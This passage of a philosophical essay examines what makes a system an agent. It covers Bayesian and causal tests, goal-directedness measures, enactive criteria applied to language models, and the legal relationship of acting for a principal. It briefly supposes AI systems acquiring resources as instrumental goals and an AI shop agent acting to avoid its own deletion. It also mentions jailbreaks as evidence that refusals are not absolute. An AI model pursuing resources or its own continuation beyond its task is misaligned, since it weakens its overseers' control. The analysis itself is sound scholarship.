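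### Agents and devices

If agency depends on which explanation is best, we need a way to compare explanations. Orseau and colleagues treat the intentional stance and the physical stance as two rival hypotheses about a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. An *agent* does whatever best promotes some goal, apart from occasional errors. For each hypothesis, they calculate how probable it makes the observed behaviour, averaging over many possible rules or many possible goals. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

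$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

This simple form assumes that the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

One test of this view compared two explanations of how a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation was that the triangle reacted only to its last move and to whatever was in the square ahead. The agent explanation was that it was trying to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was much more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability of the agent explanation was about 0.999. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because simple reactions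 would rarely have got it there. When it followed the walls, "turn right when there is a wall in front" explained its path better than a goal of avoiding walls.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When each agent hypothesis allowed only one unchanging goal, "device" explained this path better than "agent". After Orseau and colleagues let the hypothesized agents occasionally switch goals, "agent" became almost certain, even though the path was the same.

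They describe the result as a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's starting assumptions. With enough behaviour to observe, observers who start from different assumptions will often come to agree, but only if their hypotheses predict different things.

### A robot at five junctions

A smaller example shows how much depends on the alternatives. Suppose a robot can turn left or right at each of five successive junctions. Before each turn, someone moves a target to one side or the other, and the robot turns towards it all five times.

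A device that turns at random would do this with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, which is 1/32, or about 0.03. An agent that wants to reach the target and turns correctly 90% of the time would do it with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, about 0.59. So the behaviour is about 19 times as likely if the robot is an agent. Suppose we began as sceptics and gave "agent" a prior probability of only 0.1, leaving 0.9 for "random device". Then the probability that the robot is an agent becomes

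$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.59}{0.1 \times 0.59 + 0.9 \times 0.031} \approx 0.68$$

After five turns, we have moved from doubt to moderate confidence. With the even prior that Orseau and colleagues use, the posterior probability would be about 0.95.

But a random device is a weak alternative explanation. The robot might have a fixed tracking rule that turns it towards whichever side the target's signal is stronger on. Suppose that this rule also produces the correct turn 90% of the time, because the sensor sometimes errs, and that we give it a prior of 0.1, taken from the random device's prior. After five correct turns, the probability of "agent" is only 0.41, the same as that of the tracking rule.

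More turns of the same kind won't separate the agent hypothesis from the tracking rule. After ten correct turns, the probability of "agent" would be about 0.98 if the random device were its only rival, but 0.49 with the tracking rule included. We need a case where the two hypotheses predict different turns. Suppose that at a sixth junction a wall blocks the direct way, so the robot has to turn away from the target to reach it. An agent that knows about the wall will take this detour 90% of the time, while the tracking rule will produce it only by error, 10% of the time.

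| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of five correct turns | Probability after five correct turns | Probability after the detour as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random device | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Agent | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Fixed tracking rule | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

One well-chosen test distinguishes between the two explanations better than watching any number of further ordinary turns. A defender of the tracking rule can add an exception for walls and another for whatever we try next, but each exception makes the rule longer, while "it wants to reach the target" stays the same length. In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues penalise added length by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in its description.

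### Changing what an action does

The detour was informative because it changed what the robot's actions would lead to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as anything that would change its policy, the rule that links situations to actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A method based only on what a system actually does, such as Orseau and colleagues', could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

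The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but because of ice it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30, so it should go right.

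Suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has had enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that has a habit of turning right will keep turning right in both cases.

A further experiment can show what the mouse is pursuing. If the experimenters give it the cheese wherever it ends up, and it then stops adjusting to the ice, reaching a particular square was only a means to getting the cheese. This kind of experiment is useful when a system could be pursuing any of several things that normally go together.

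Under this definition, failing to adapt counts against a system only if it could have found out about the change. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies exactly the right agents, but they assume that every agent responds optimally to every change, which people don't. For example, someone who keeps taking a closed road to work still has the goal of getting there, even though she is adapting badly.

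Adaptation also gives List's realism some support. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt simulated a doctor treating patients with two diseases that could not be observed directly. By changing the diseases in the population and recording only how the doctor's treatment policy changed, they worked out how common the diseases were and how one affected the other. They recovered the causal structure with high accuracy even when the doctor sometimes chose the worse treatment. So a system that adapts well to many changes carries information about how its world works. This is a fact about the system, but it doesn't settle whether the information takes the form of beliefs.

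### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test says only whether something is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, who include two of the same researchers, wanted a matter of degree. They also found that the earlier method could give different answers for the same situation, depending on which parts of the model the researcher had labelled as changeable mechanisms. They went back to Dennett's idea of useful prediction and gave it a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG:

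$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^* \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^*(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual policy, *U* is the goal we suspect it of having, and *D* is each of its decisions in turn. Pa with the subscript *D* is the information that the decision depends on, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. Since even a clumsy system can have a goal, the set Π with the subscript *U* contains a model for every level of success at *U*, from the worst to the best. Each model is as random as its level of success allows. The formula picks the model that best predicts what the system does and measures how much better that model predicts than random guessing does. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

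Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse gives a probability of 0.8 that it goes towards the cheese. The model's average score, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

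A mouse that always ran away from it would too. The measure reflects how unlikely a system's results are to be accidental, and consistent failure is no more likely to be accidental than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and that doubling all the values in a goal doesn't change the score.

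They tested the measure in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. Making the policy more random lowered its score. Enlarging the target from one square to two lowered the best policy's score for the stated goal from 37.8 to 21.4, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of trying. But its score for whatever goal fitted it best fell only from 34.3 to 32.1, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the target and so still looked strongly directed at that part.

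The robot at the junctions shows a limitation of MEG. If the robot turns correctly 90% of the time, it scores about 0.37 per junction, or 1.84 out of a possible 3.47 for all five. A robot that turns correctly just as often because it follows the fixed tracking rule gets the same score. MEG can't distinguish the two robots because it compares a goal with random behaviour and not with other rules. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG reflects only the conditions in which we observe a system, and suggest that applying it to behaviour under experimental changes might help.

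The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. A system that always responds the same way to a given input is perfectly directed towards producing its own outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. Measurements of current models, discussed in a later section, use other goals. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accept that agency is relative to a "frame" of chosen variables. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that covers only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden. The next section discusses a stronger claim of this kind by David Abel and co-authors.

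Once we specify which choices and outcomes we mean, it is a fact that Mr Jones can't water the grass, so his case doesn't make agency once again depend on the observer.

### Profiles instead of a threshold

A single number can still hide differences between systems. In a paper that they have since updated, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agents by how far they have each of seven capacities:

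1. *Representation:* detecting and representing the environment, its own state and the actions open to it.
2. *Goal-directedness:* having or acquiring goals and using its resources to achieve them.
3. *Expectation:* assigning expected values to those actions.
4. *Decision-making:* selecting and starting an action on the basis of those values or other criteria.
5. *Planning and self-monitoring:* forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
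6. *Learning:* noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
7. *Autonomy:* doing all this more or less without outside control or intervention.

Like Dung's dimensions, these capacities vary separately, so Chai and Railton think we can't rank agents on one scale. A sponge larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A program like AlphaGo is far better at pursuing a long-term goal but can do nothing except play Go. To say which is more of an agent, we would have to decide how much skill at planning makes up for a narrow range of action, and nothing about agency determines the answer. A profile of a system's separate capacities avoids this question, and someone deciding whether to leave the system unsupervised needs to know what it can plan and learn,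 not its overall rank.

Profiles also fit the way agency could have evolved. On Chai and Railton's account, simple agents came first and could already solve the problems of staying alive and reproducing. If agency required all seven capacities in full, the first agent would have had to have all of them from the start.

Agency still has a lower boundary. Chai and Railton write that not all systems are agents, and that a larva is fundamentally different from a grain of sand that a current carries along the same path. They give the reason this section began with, that we can best explain the larva's movements as organised around a task. We can use profiles to describe how agents differ, but we still need the test of best explanation to decide which systems get a profile.

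### Thermostats

Thermostats are a good test of that boundary. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett called them the simplest artefacts that can sustain the intentional stance. On their account, we can describe a thermostat as a device that starts heating when the temperature falls below a setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature near the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Neither is clearly the better explanation, so defining an agent as whatever is best explained by its goals doesn't settle whether a thermostat is one.

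The other tests give different results. By MEG, a thermostat that always switches the heating correctly gets the maximum score, like the mouse that always finds the cheese. But suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. In a cold room, the thermostat will keep switching it on and make the room colder. Since it doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat *together with the process that created it*, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a different environment, but the policy is fixed after training and generally doesn't.

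It seems wrong to credit the thermostat with adapting, because its designers do all of that. It is more natural to call them the agents and the thermostat their instrument. A training process is a better candidate, since it changes the policy without anyone deciding what the new policy should be. A system can also adapt after its trained parameters stop changing. MacDermott and colleagues note in their post that people can teach a language model some things in the prompt. If a user explains that two buttons have swapped functions, and the model then presses the other one, it has passed a small version of the test without retraining.

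The thermostat responds only to changes in temperature and brings about the same result each time, so it is goal-directed in a very narrow way. Unlike the mouse, it can't respond to changes in the effects of its own actions. This difference seems more important than the one between a thermostat and a rock.

### When we understand the mechanism

It may seem that we explain a system by its goals only when we don't know how it works. If so, some systems would stop counting as agents with each advance in engineering, and we would stop counting as agents once the science of the brain was complete.

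List comes close to accepting this view for simple machines. He considers a chess computer that examines the possible moves and chooses the one with the highest value. We could also describe it as a system that passes from each position to a fixed next position, without mentioning choices or goals. Since this description seems to explain its behaviour equally well, List thinks we shouldn't credit the computer with free will. In a footnote, he acknowledges the possible reply that if we have to use the computer's values to say which position comes next, we haven't eliminated its goal. The reply seems right, because without those values the "rule" would be an astronomically long list of positions and moves, and it wouldn't explain why those moves were on it.

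For people, List answers that a description at one level doesn't make a description at another level wrong. Neuroscientists may one day trace every nerve signal that raises my arm, but my intention to vote yes will still explain why I raised it, because I would have raised it even if the signals had been slightly different. If this argument works for people, it also gives some support to treating the chess computer as an agent, since the computer would make the same move on different hardware. So it seems better to count the computer as an agent with a very narrow range of choices, whether or not we also say it has free will.

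Sometimes, though, learning how a thing works shows that it had no goal. Suppose a robot has turned towards a target at five junctions, and we open it up. We find a sensor on each side, wired so that the stronger signal steers the wheels. Nothing in the robot represents the target's location or compares routes, and we can predict that it will drive into the wall at the sixth junction. "It wants to reach the target" was a useful summary of the first five turns, but it was false and would have led us to predict the wrong move at the sixth.

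The second robot has a map, a stored location for the target, and a program that works out where each turn would lead and selects the one that leads to the target. We could describe every step without using the word "goal", but our description would still include something that functions as a goal and explains why this robot takes the detour.

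## The view that an agent must have purposes of its own

The robot with the map has a target only because an engineer stored one in it. If she had stored a different location, the robot would have gone there instead, and neither result would have been better for the robot. Some philosophers and biologists conclude that the purpose is hers and that the robot is only her instrument. In their view, a system is an agent only if a goal explains what it does and the standard by which it succeeds or fails is its own.

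The most exact version of this view comes from the enactive approach, which starts from how living bodies keep themselves going. Its definition of an agent doesn't require beliefs, reasons or personhood. Even bacteria meet this definition, but most robots don't, and two supporters of the approach have used it to argue that language models aren't agents either.

### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde began by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment. They hoped this description would be uncontroversial, and turned it into three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

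*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by producing the membrane that encloses it. A gas in a tank is bounded only by the tank, and a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of its activity and doesn't merely undergo it. We can't require an agent to supply the energy for what it does, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Nor can we always find the source by measuring what influences what. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way after the first instant. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

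$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions on their interaction. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third distinguishes them because, for some period *T*, the system changes one of the conditions, *p*, in a way that the environment typically doesn't. The diver's leg muscles, for example, change the condition from solid ground to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

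*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by a norm that comes from the system itself and that it can fail to meet. Planets can't fail to obey the law of gravity, so they have no norm. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start in her own body, but they serve no goal of hers, so they aren't actions.

For a living thing, the most basic norm is its own continued existence. Its parts decay unless the whole keeps working, so some events are good for it and others bad, whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

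| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the process benefits the cell | No |
| A person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium steering towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

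Something can go well for a system without the system doing anything. Warmth, for example, is good for a kitten by the kitten's own norm, but its mother provides it.

### A bacterium on a sugar gradient

A bacterium swims by rotating long filaments called flagella, and it can reverse their rotation. It can sense whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling, but not where the sugar is. By changing how often it reverses the rotation, it tends to end up where there is more sugar.

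The bacterium has individuality because its metabolism makes both the molecules that carry out its chemical reactions and the membrane that holds those molecules together. Most of the reactions would stop without the membrane, and nothing would repair the membrane if the reactions stopped.

It has a norm because of the same dependence. Sugar is good for it because its metabolism needs sugar, and a poison that breaks down its membrane is bad for it, whether or not any biologist judges them so.

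It also satisfies the asymmetry condition. A current might carry it to the sugar, but when it swims there, it changes its own relation to its surroundings, and the change helps keep it alive.

Barandiaran and colleagues qualify this case by describing a bacterium whose steering *depends on its metabolism*. Another bacterium might have flagella that respond to a certain molecule whether or not the cell can digest it. In a dish of an indigestible lookalike, it would swim towards the highest concentration and starve there. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat useful behaviour produced by a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the organism, as a reflex does. So a creature can be alive and move towards food without clearly being an agent on their account.

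They also deny that only living things can be agents. A network of habits can sustain itself too, since acting on a habit strengthens it. A person may act to preserve a way of life as well as a body. Norms can even come from society, if the individual internalises them and succeeds or fails by them. But they say that a system that merely optimises a function somebody else has fixed is not a model of an agent.

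### Language models as libraries that talk

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three enactive conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that it fails two and partly fails the third. They grant that it would easily count as an agent on the view that minds work by drawing inferences from representations of the world.

A language model does not meet the individuality condition because people build and maintain it, and its own activity does nothing to produce it. It is also unclear what would count as the individual. The candidates include the text passing through the model, the mathematical operations that transform this text, and the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is computing.

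A language model does not meet the normativity condition because performing badly does not threaten its existence. Training adjusted it to reduce an error that engineers had defined, and this error plays no part in keeping the model in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that models often repeat a mistake until someone asks them to look for it.

Asymmetry is the condition a language model comes closest to meeting. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt. But each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly determines what it will respond to. Developers strengthen this effect by adding memory, planning and tools. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some control of his life by leaving himself notes and photographs. They think these additions make the system more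 of a source of its activity but don't give it an identity or norms of its own.

Their point about mistakes is the weakest of these reasons because, as they say, developers now often build planning and self-correction into "reasoning" models. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from whether the criteria it uses are its own. They think language models meet neither condition, because the models can't evaluate their outputs without outside signals. That seems too strong for a model that finds and corrects an error in its own proof. But the model is still applying a standard of proof it acquired from training, so whether its criteria are its own remains open.

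Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are agents, call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". An automaton carries out complicated operations without supervision, but people define what the operations are for. ChatGPT can also converse, because it was trained on so much human writing. Its outputs look purposeful because the people who wrote its training texts had purposes. For example, its cake recipes include preheating the oven because cooks wanted their cakes to rise. Further training then keeps its answers within limits that people find acceptable.

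This explains how text can show signs of purpose when its producer has none, but not whether a particular system has a purpose. People also learn recipes from other people and sometimes want a cake themselves, so learning from others does not rule out having a purpose of one's own.

### Objectives set in advance

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, rely more directly on where a system's goals come from. They argue that a genuine agent adapts to its surroundings in pursuit of its own aims, whereas current AI systems optimise outcomes their designers specified, within limits set by their programming and training data. They conclude that these systems' goal-directedness is more apparent than real, but don't rule out that a future system could be an agent, even without being conscious.

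Formosa and colleagues' own example of a basic agent is a bacterium, whose goal is survival. A bacterium didn't choose this goal and can't give it up. If a fixed goal that came from elsewhere doesn't disqualify the bacterium, it shouldn't disqualify a machine. Formosa and colleagues can still rely on the other half of their argument, that AI systems adapt too rigidly. They write that language models can't learn from experience as it happens, though a model can learn from its prompt that two buttons have swapped functions and retain this at least until the conversation ends.

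They also compare AI systems to people whose upbringing was oppressive. Both have values that others imposed, and the systems can't examine and revise theirs. The comparison is reasonable in their discussion of full autonomy, which requires people to reflect on their values and make them their own, but it doesn't extend to agency in general. A woman whose family taught her never to contradict a man may lack autonomy in an important respect, but she still acts when she cooks dinner or keeps silent.

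### Optimisation and norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, thinks that no system built entirely by optimisation could be an agent, however capable it became. Sarma distinguishes being governed by a norm from following rules. A rule forbids a particular output, while a norm such as "don't assert what you have no evidence for" applies to situations that nobody has listed. The argument has four steps:

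1. An agent must be able to respond to norms.
2. This requires treating some boundaries as absolute, so that no amount of benefit can buy a violation. It also requires a mechanism that stops the system when it is about to cross one, without first calculating whether stopping would pay.
3. In an optimised system, maximising a single score determines every step. Training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into that score.
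4. Such a system therefore has only preferences of different strengths, which will always yield to a large enough reward on the other side.

If a system values accuracy at 100 points and pleasing the user at 101, for example, it will give up accuracy to please the user. Sarma contrasts an autopilot with a human pilot in a storm. When the instruments contradict each other, the autopilot keeps calculating the best course from meaningless readings. The pilot stops relying on them because carrying on would be impermissible, not because stopping scores higher.

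The first step sets a much higher standard than the enactive view does. A bacterium has a norm in the sense that things can go well or badly for it, but nothing suggests that it treats any boundary as absolute. Sarma's argument could therefore succeed as an argument about accountability even if many systems still count as agents.

The third step is the most doubtful. Sarma considers the objection that natural selection is also an optimiser, so the argument would exclude human beings. Sarma replies that selection shaped the human brain but doesn't control each thing the brain does. Evolution produced mechanisms that follow their own logic, including the ones that let us override an impulse.

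This is a good reply, but it also applies to language models. Training changes a model's parameters to improve a score. The finished model calculates which words are likely to come next and doesn't ordinarily calculate the score its answer would have earned. The score explains why the model has these parameters, much as reproductive success explains why people have the brains they do.

An optimiser can also produce something that doesn't optimise. An engineer might test a thousand control programs for a crane and keep the one with the highest score, which includes an instruction to cut the power whenever someone steps under the load. Although she chose the program by comparing scores, it stops the crane without comparing anything. This rule is far from a general sensitivity to norms, but it shows that a system selected by a single score can still have an unconditional stop.

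Sarma replies to cases like this that a disposition produced by training is just a weighted part of the reward, and cites "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses to do. Jailbreaks are evidence that a model's refusals are not absolute. But people also break their principles under pressure, and we need experiments to find out how firm a given system's boundaries are, because we can't infer this from the mathematics of training.

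### Does it matter who gave the system its goal?

These arguments often depend on the inference that a system's goal isn't its own because a designer gave it that goal. The inference is invalid without the further premise that a goal from outside a system can't be the system's own. If that premise were true, hardly anyone would have goals of their own. Natural selection gave us hunger and fear, and other people taught us to care about money, good manners and football.

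A designer makes a tool to serve her own purposes, whereas natural selection has none, but something made to serve another's purposes can still have purposes of its own. Breeders chose which dogs to mate because they wanted dogs that would herd sheep, yet a sheepdog itself wants to herd, sometimes when nobody has asked it to. Similarly, a father may teach his daughter the violin because he wants a musician in the family, and twenty years later her love of playing is her own.

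Suppose that chemists assemble a copy of a natural bacterium, molecule by molecule, because they want it to clean up a sugar spill. The copy and the original swim up the same sugar gradient by the same mechanism, and both die if they fail. It would be arbitrary to call only one of them an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues hope that researchers will synthesise agents, so they can't reject the copy because chemists made it. Their rule against "externally fixed" functions should therefore not be read as excluding systems because of their origins.

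Designers don't specify every goal that their systems come to pursue. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) holds that the ends of artefacts are "imposed from without", but also that new goals can arise when an artefact meets a complicated environment. If training rewards long-term planning and resources are scarce, a system may need to acquire resources even though nobody told it to. A later section considers the evidence for such behaviour. Such a system does more than its designers specified, but it isn't independent of them, because its new goals are still means to an end that someone else supplied.

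A better argument appeals to present control rather than origin. The engineer can still change the robot's target, whereas the father can't remove his daughter's love of the violin. An AI agent planning a holiday may likewise switch to doing its user's accounts after a single sentence from her. That is a good reason to deny that it has any lasting attachment to holidays. But a newly hired assistant also changes tasks when asked, because she has a more stable aim of doing her job. The control argument therefore leaves open whether the AI agent has a stable aim of carrying out requests.

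### Having something at stake

Enactive writers reply differently to the cases of selection and upbringing, arguing that the bacterium differs from the robot because it has something to lose. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly contrasts a machine whose designer assigned its target with a self-maintaining network whose continued existence determines what counts as success. For full agency, it also requires a system to adjust what it does in light of what hasn't happened yet.

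The reply is right that the two cases differ. A bacterium falls apart if it never finds sugar. The robot's failure to find its target may bother someone, but it does not damage the robot.

It is less clear that this difference gives a system a purpose. A candle flame also maintains itself, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. The flame goes out if the wax runs out, but it doesn't follow that the flame ought to keep burning or is trying to. An enactivist can say that the flame lacks asymmetry, because it doesn't regulate its relation to its surroundings. That would explain why the flame isn't an agent, but not how "that ought to happen" follows from "this will stop unless that happens". Barandiaran and colleagues treat this inference as valid for living things, and a critic can reasonably ask for an argument.

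Some purposes also conflict with survival. A hunger striker who refuses food for a cause is clearly acting. Enactivists can try to explain her action because, on their view, norms can come from habits and identities as well as metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as "a mesh of habits" that asserts its identity by acting, so the hunger striker may be preserving who she is even as she harms her body. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory less restrictive. If a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is enough, an artificial system might have one without having a body that can die.

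An artificial system would be much closer to the bacterium if it continually made and replaced its own parts and would corrode beyond repair if it stopped. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger isn't a convincing candidate for agency, because its parts don't depend on its running. If its battery runs out, it stops, but someone can recharge it a month later.

Software could come fairly close too. An AI agent might run an online poster shop, keeping records, waking itself every hour, ordering stock and setting prices. The shop's income pays for the computers the agent runs on, and if the money runs out, the hosting company deletes it. When the account gets low, the agent holds a sale. Its activity helps to keep it going, and it regulates that activity by how well it is doing. Someone might keep a backup, but biologists can also freeze and revive bacteria, so being able to restore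 the agent doesn't show that nothing is at stake.

On the enactive definition, this system has a reasonable claim to be an agent, even though a designer set it up to sell posters. Suppose its owner now decides to pay for the computers herself. The program runs as before and still tries to sell posters, but its existence no longer depends on selling them, so on the enactive view it has lost its claim to be an agent. An enactivist could accept this, since swimming towards sugar would also mean something different for a bacterium that no longer needed food. But it seems more natural to say that the program has the same goal as before and less at stake. Whether a system has a goal is a separate question from whether it has a stake in achieving it, and the enactive account is better at answering the second.

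### Agency relative to a frame

The poster shop raises another difficulty, because "it" could refer to several things. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difficulty affects every case. The paper divides the enactive definition into four properties and claims that a system has each of them only relative to our arbitrary choices, which together form a *reference frame*.

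- *A boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what she is doing, we may count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. With a learning program, we could count the whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers.
- *Being the source of its actions.* Whether we identify a system as the source depends on which variables we include in our causal model.
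- *Having a goal.* Every system behaves as if it had some goal. We could say that a rock wants to roll downhill, or that it wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless we need a further principle, such as Dennett's test of useful prediction.
- *Adapting.* A program that follows a fixed rule is adaptive if we count every change in its output, but not if we count only changes in the rule.

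Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they don't know which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about goals. They hold that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, so it can't be objective.

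We can test the argument by moving the boundary of the poster shop. If we first draw it around the language model alone, the model fails all three enactive conditions. Its parameters are the same after a day's trading as before, it does nothing until the surrounding software sends it text, and the company that owns it will keep it whether or not the posters sell.

If we draw the boundary around the whole running system, meaning the model, its records, its schedule and its bank account, then the system starts actions without an outside prompt and depends on its own success. So it plausibly meets the conditions of asymmetry and normativity. Its individuality is still doubtful, because a technician outside the system has to repair its software.

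If we include the technician, whose wages come from the sales, the repairs also come from within the system. This larger system meets all three conditions about as well as a small business does. Tomczyk defends this kind of result in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, arguing that systems that include human beings can be autonomous agents. So without any change in the shop, the answer to "Is it an agent?" goes from no to perhaps to yes as we include more in the system.

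Barandiaran and colleagues argue against leaving an agent's boundary to an observer. An observer who draws boundaries is already an agent. If her own boundary depended on another observer, that observer would need another, and so on without end, so some agents must draw their own boundaries. This is a good argument against the idea that observers *create* agents. But Abel and colleagues need only claim that whether something is an agent is relative to a frame, and a frame doesn't require an observer. A train has one speed relative to the ground and another relative to a second train, whether or not anyone is there to measure them.

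The reply that worked for Mr Jones and his broken sprinkler is also more effective here. Moving the boundary changes which thing we are describing, so "The model is not an agent" and "The running shop is an agent" could both be true. Abel and colleagues anticipate that boundaries may seem to be a special case, and they also rest their argument on the other properties. But the choices about those properties aren't all arbitrary either. We can test whether a rock would take another route if someone blocked its way, and it wouldn't. We can also test whether it would fall apart if it didn't roll.

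The enactive definition also gives a reason to prefer some boundaries to others. It groups together processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. This works well for the bacterium, whose metabolism and membrane depend on each other, while the sugar in the water doesn't depend on the bacterium. By the same test, the language model on its own is a poor candidate, since nothing in it depends on what it does. The technician is harder to place, because her work for the shop would end without the sales and so belongs to the network, but she herself would find another job.

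Dependence comes in degrees, and Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often decides what counts as changing the conditions of an interaction and what counts as part of the interaction itself. This allows for borderline cases, but some boundaries are still better than others. The choice of boundary also limits what follows from the verdict on ChatGPT, because a model that fails the conditions by itself may be part of a larger system that meets more of them.

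## Acting for a principal: what the relationship consists of

The engineer's robot had no purpose except the one she stored in it, and that counted against it as an agent in the capacity sense. But an agent in the representative sense should pursue someone else's purpose, as an estate agent does when she sells a client's house. So a system that fails the enactive definition might still be able to represent someone, depending on what representing someone involves.

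### Hobbes's actors and authors

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes took his terms from the theatre. An *actor* represents the words and actions of another, on the stage or in ordinary life. If the other party owns those words and actions, he is their *author*, and the actor acts by his authority. Hobbes compared an author's right to do an act with an owner's right to possess goods. The author can license somebody else to do the act for him.

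Under Hobbes's theory, if an actor makes an agreement within his commission, it binds the author as if the author had made it himself. If the actor goes beyond his commission, the agreement doesn't bind the author, and if he only pretends to have a commission, it binds the actor alone. Hobbes wrote that anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has does so "at his own peril".

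Almost anything can be represented in this way. An overseer can act for a bridge, and a guardian for a child. But a bridge can't authorise anyone, so the overseer's authority has to come from the people who own or govern the bridge. Hobbes therefore distinguished the party an actor represents from the party who authorises him, though the two are usually the same.

### The elements of the legal relationship

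In the United States, judges developed the modern rules case by case. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes the main ones. Courts often rely on the Restatement, though it isn't a statute. Its first section defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when a principal shows agreement to an agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so.

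The principal must *manifest* assent, which means showing it by words or conduct. Suppose Nora hopes that a friend will book a flight for her. If she gives no sign of this, he isn't her agent, even if he guesses what she wants.

The agent must act on the principal's behalf, and being helpful isn't enough. A shop assistant who finds you shoes that fit has helped you, but she was acting for the shop. Likewise, an airline that sells Nora a ticket is the other party to her contract, however good its service.

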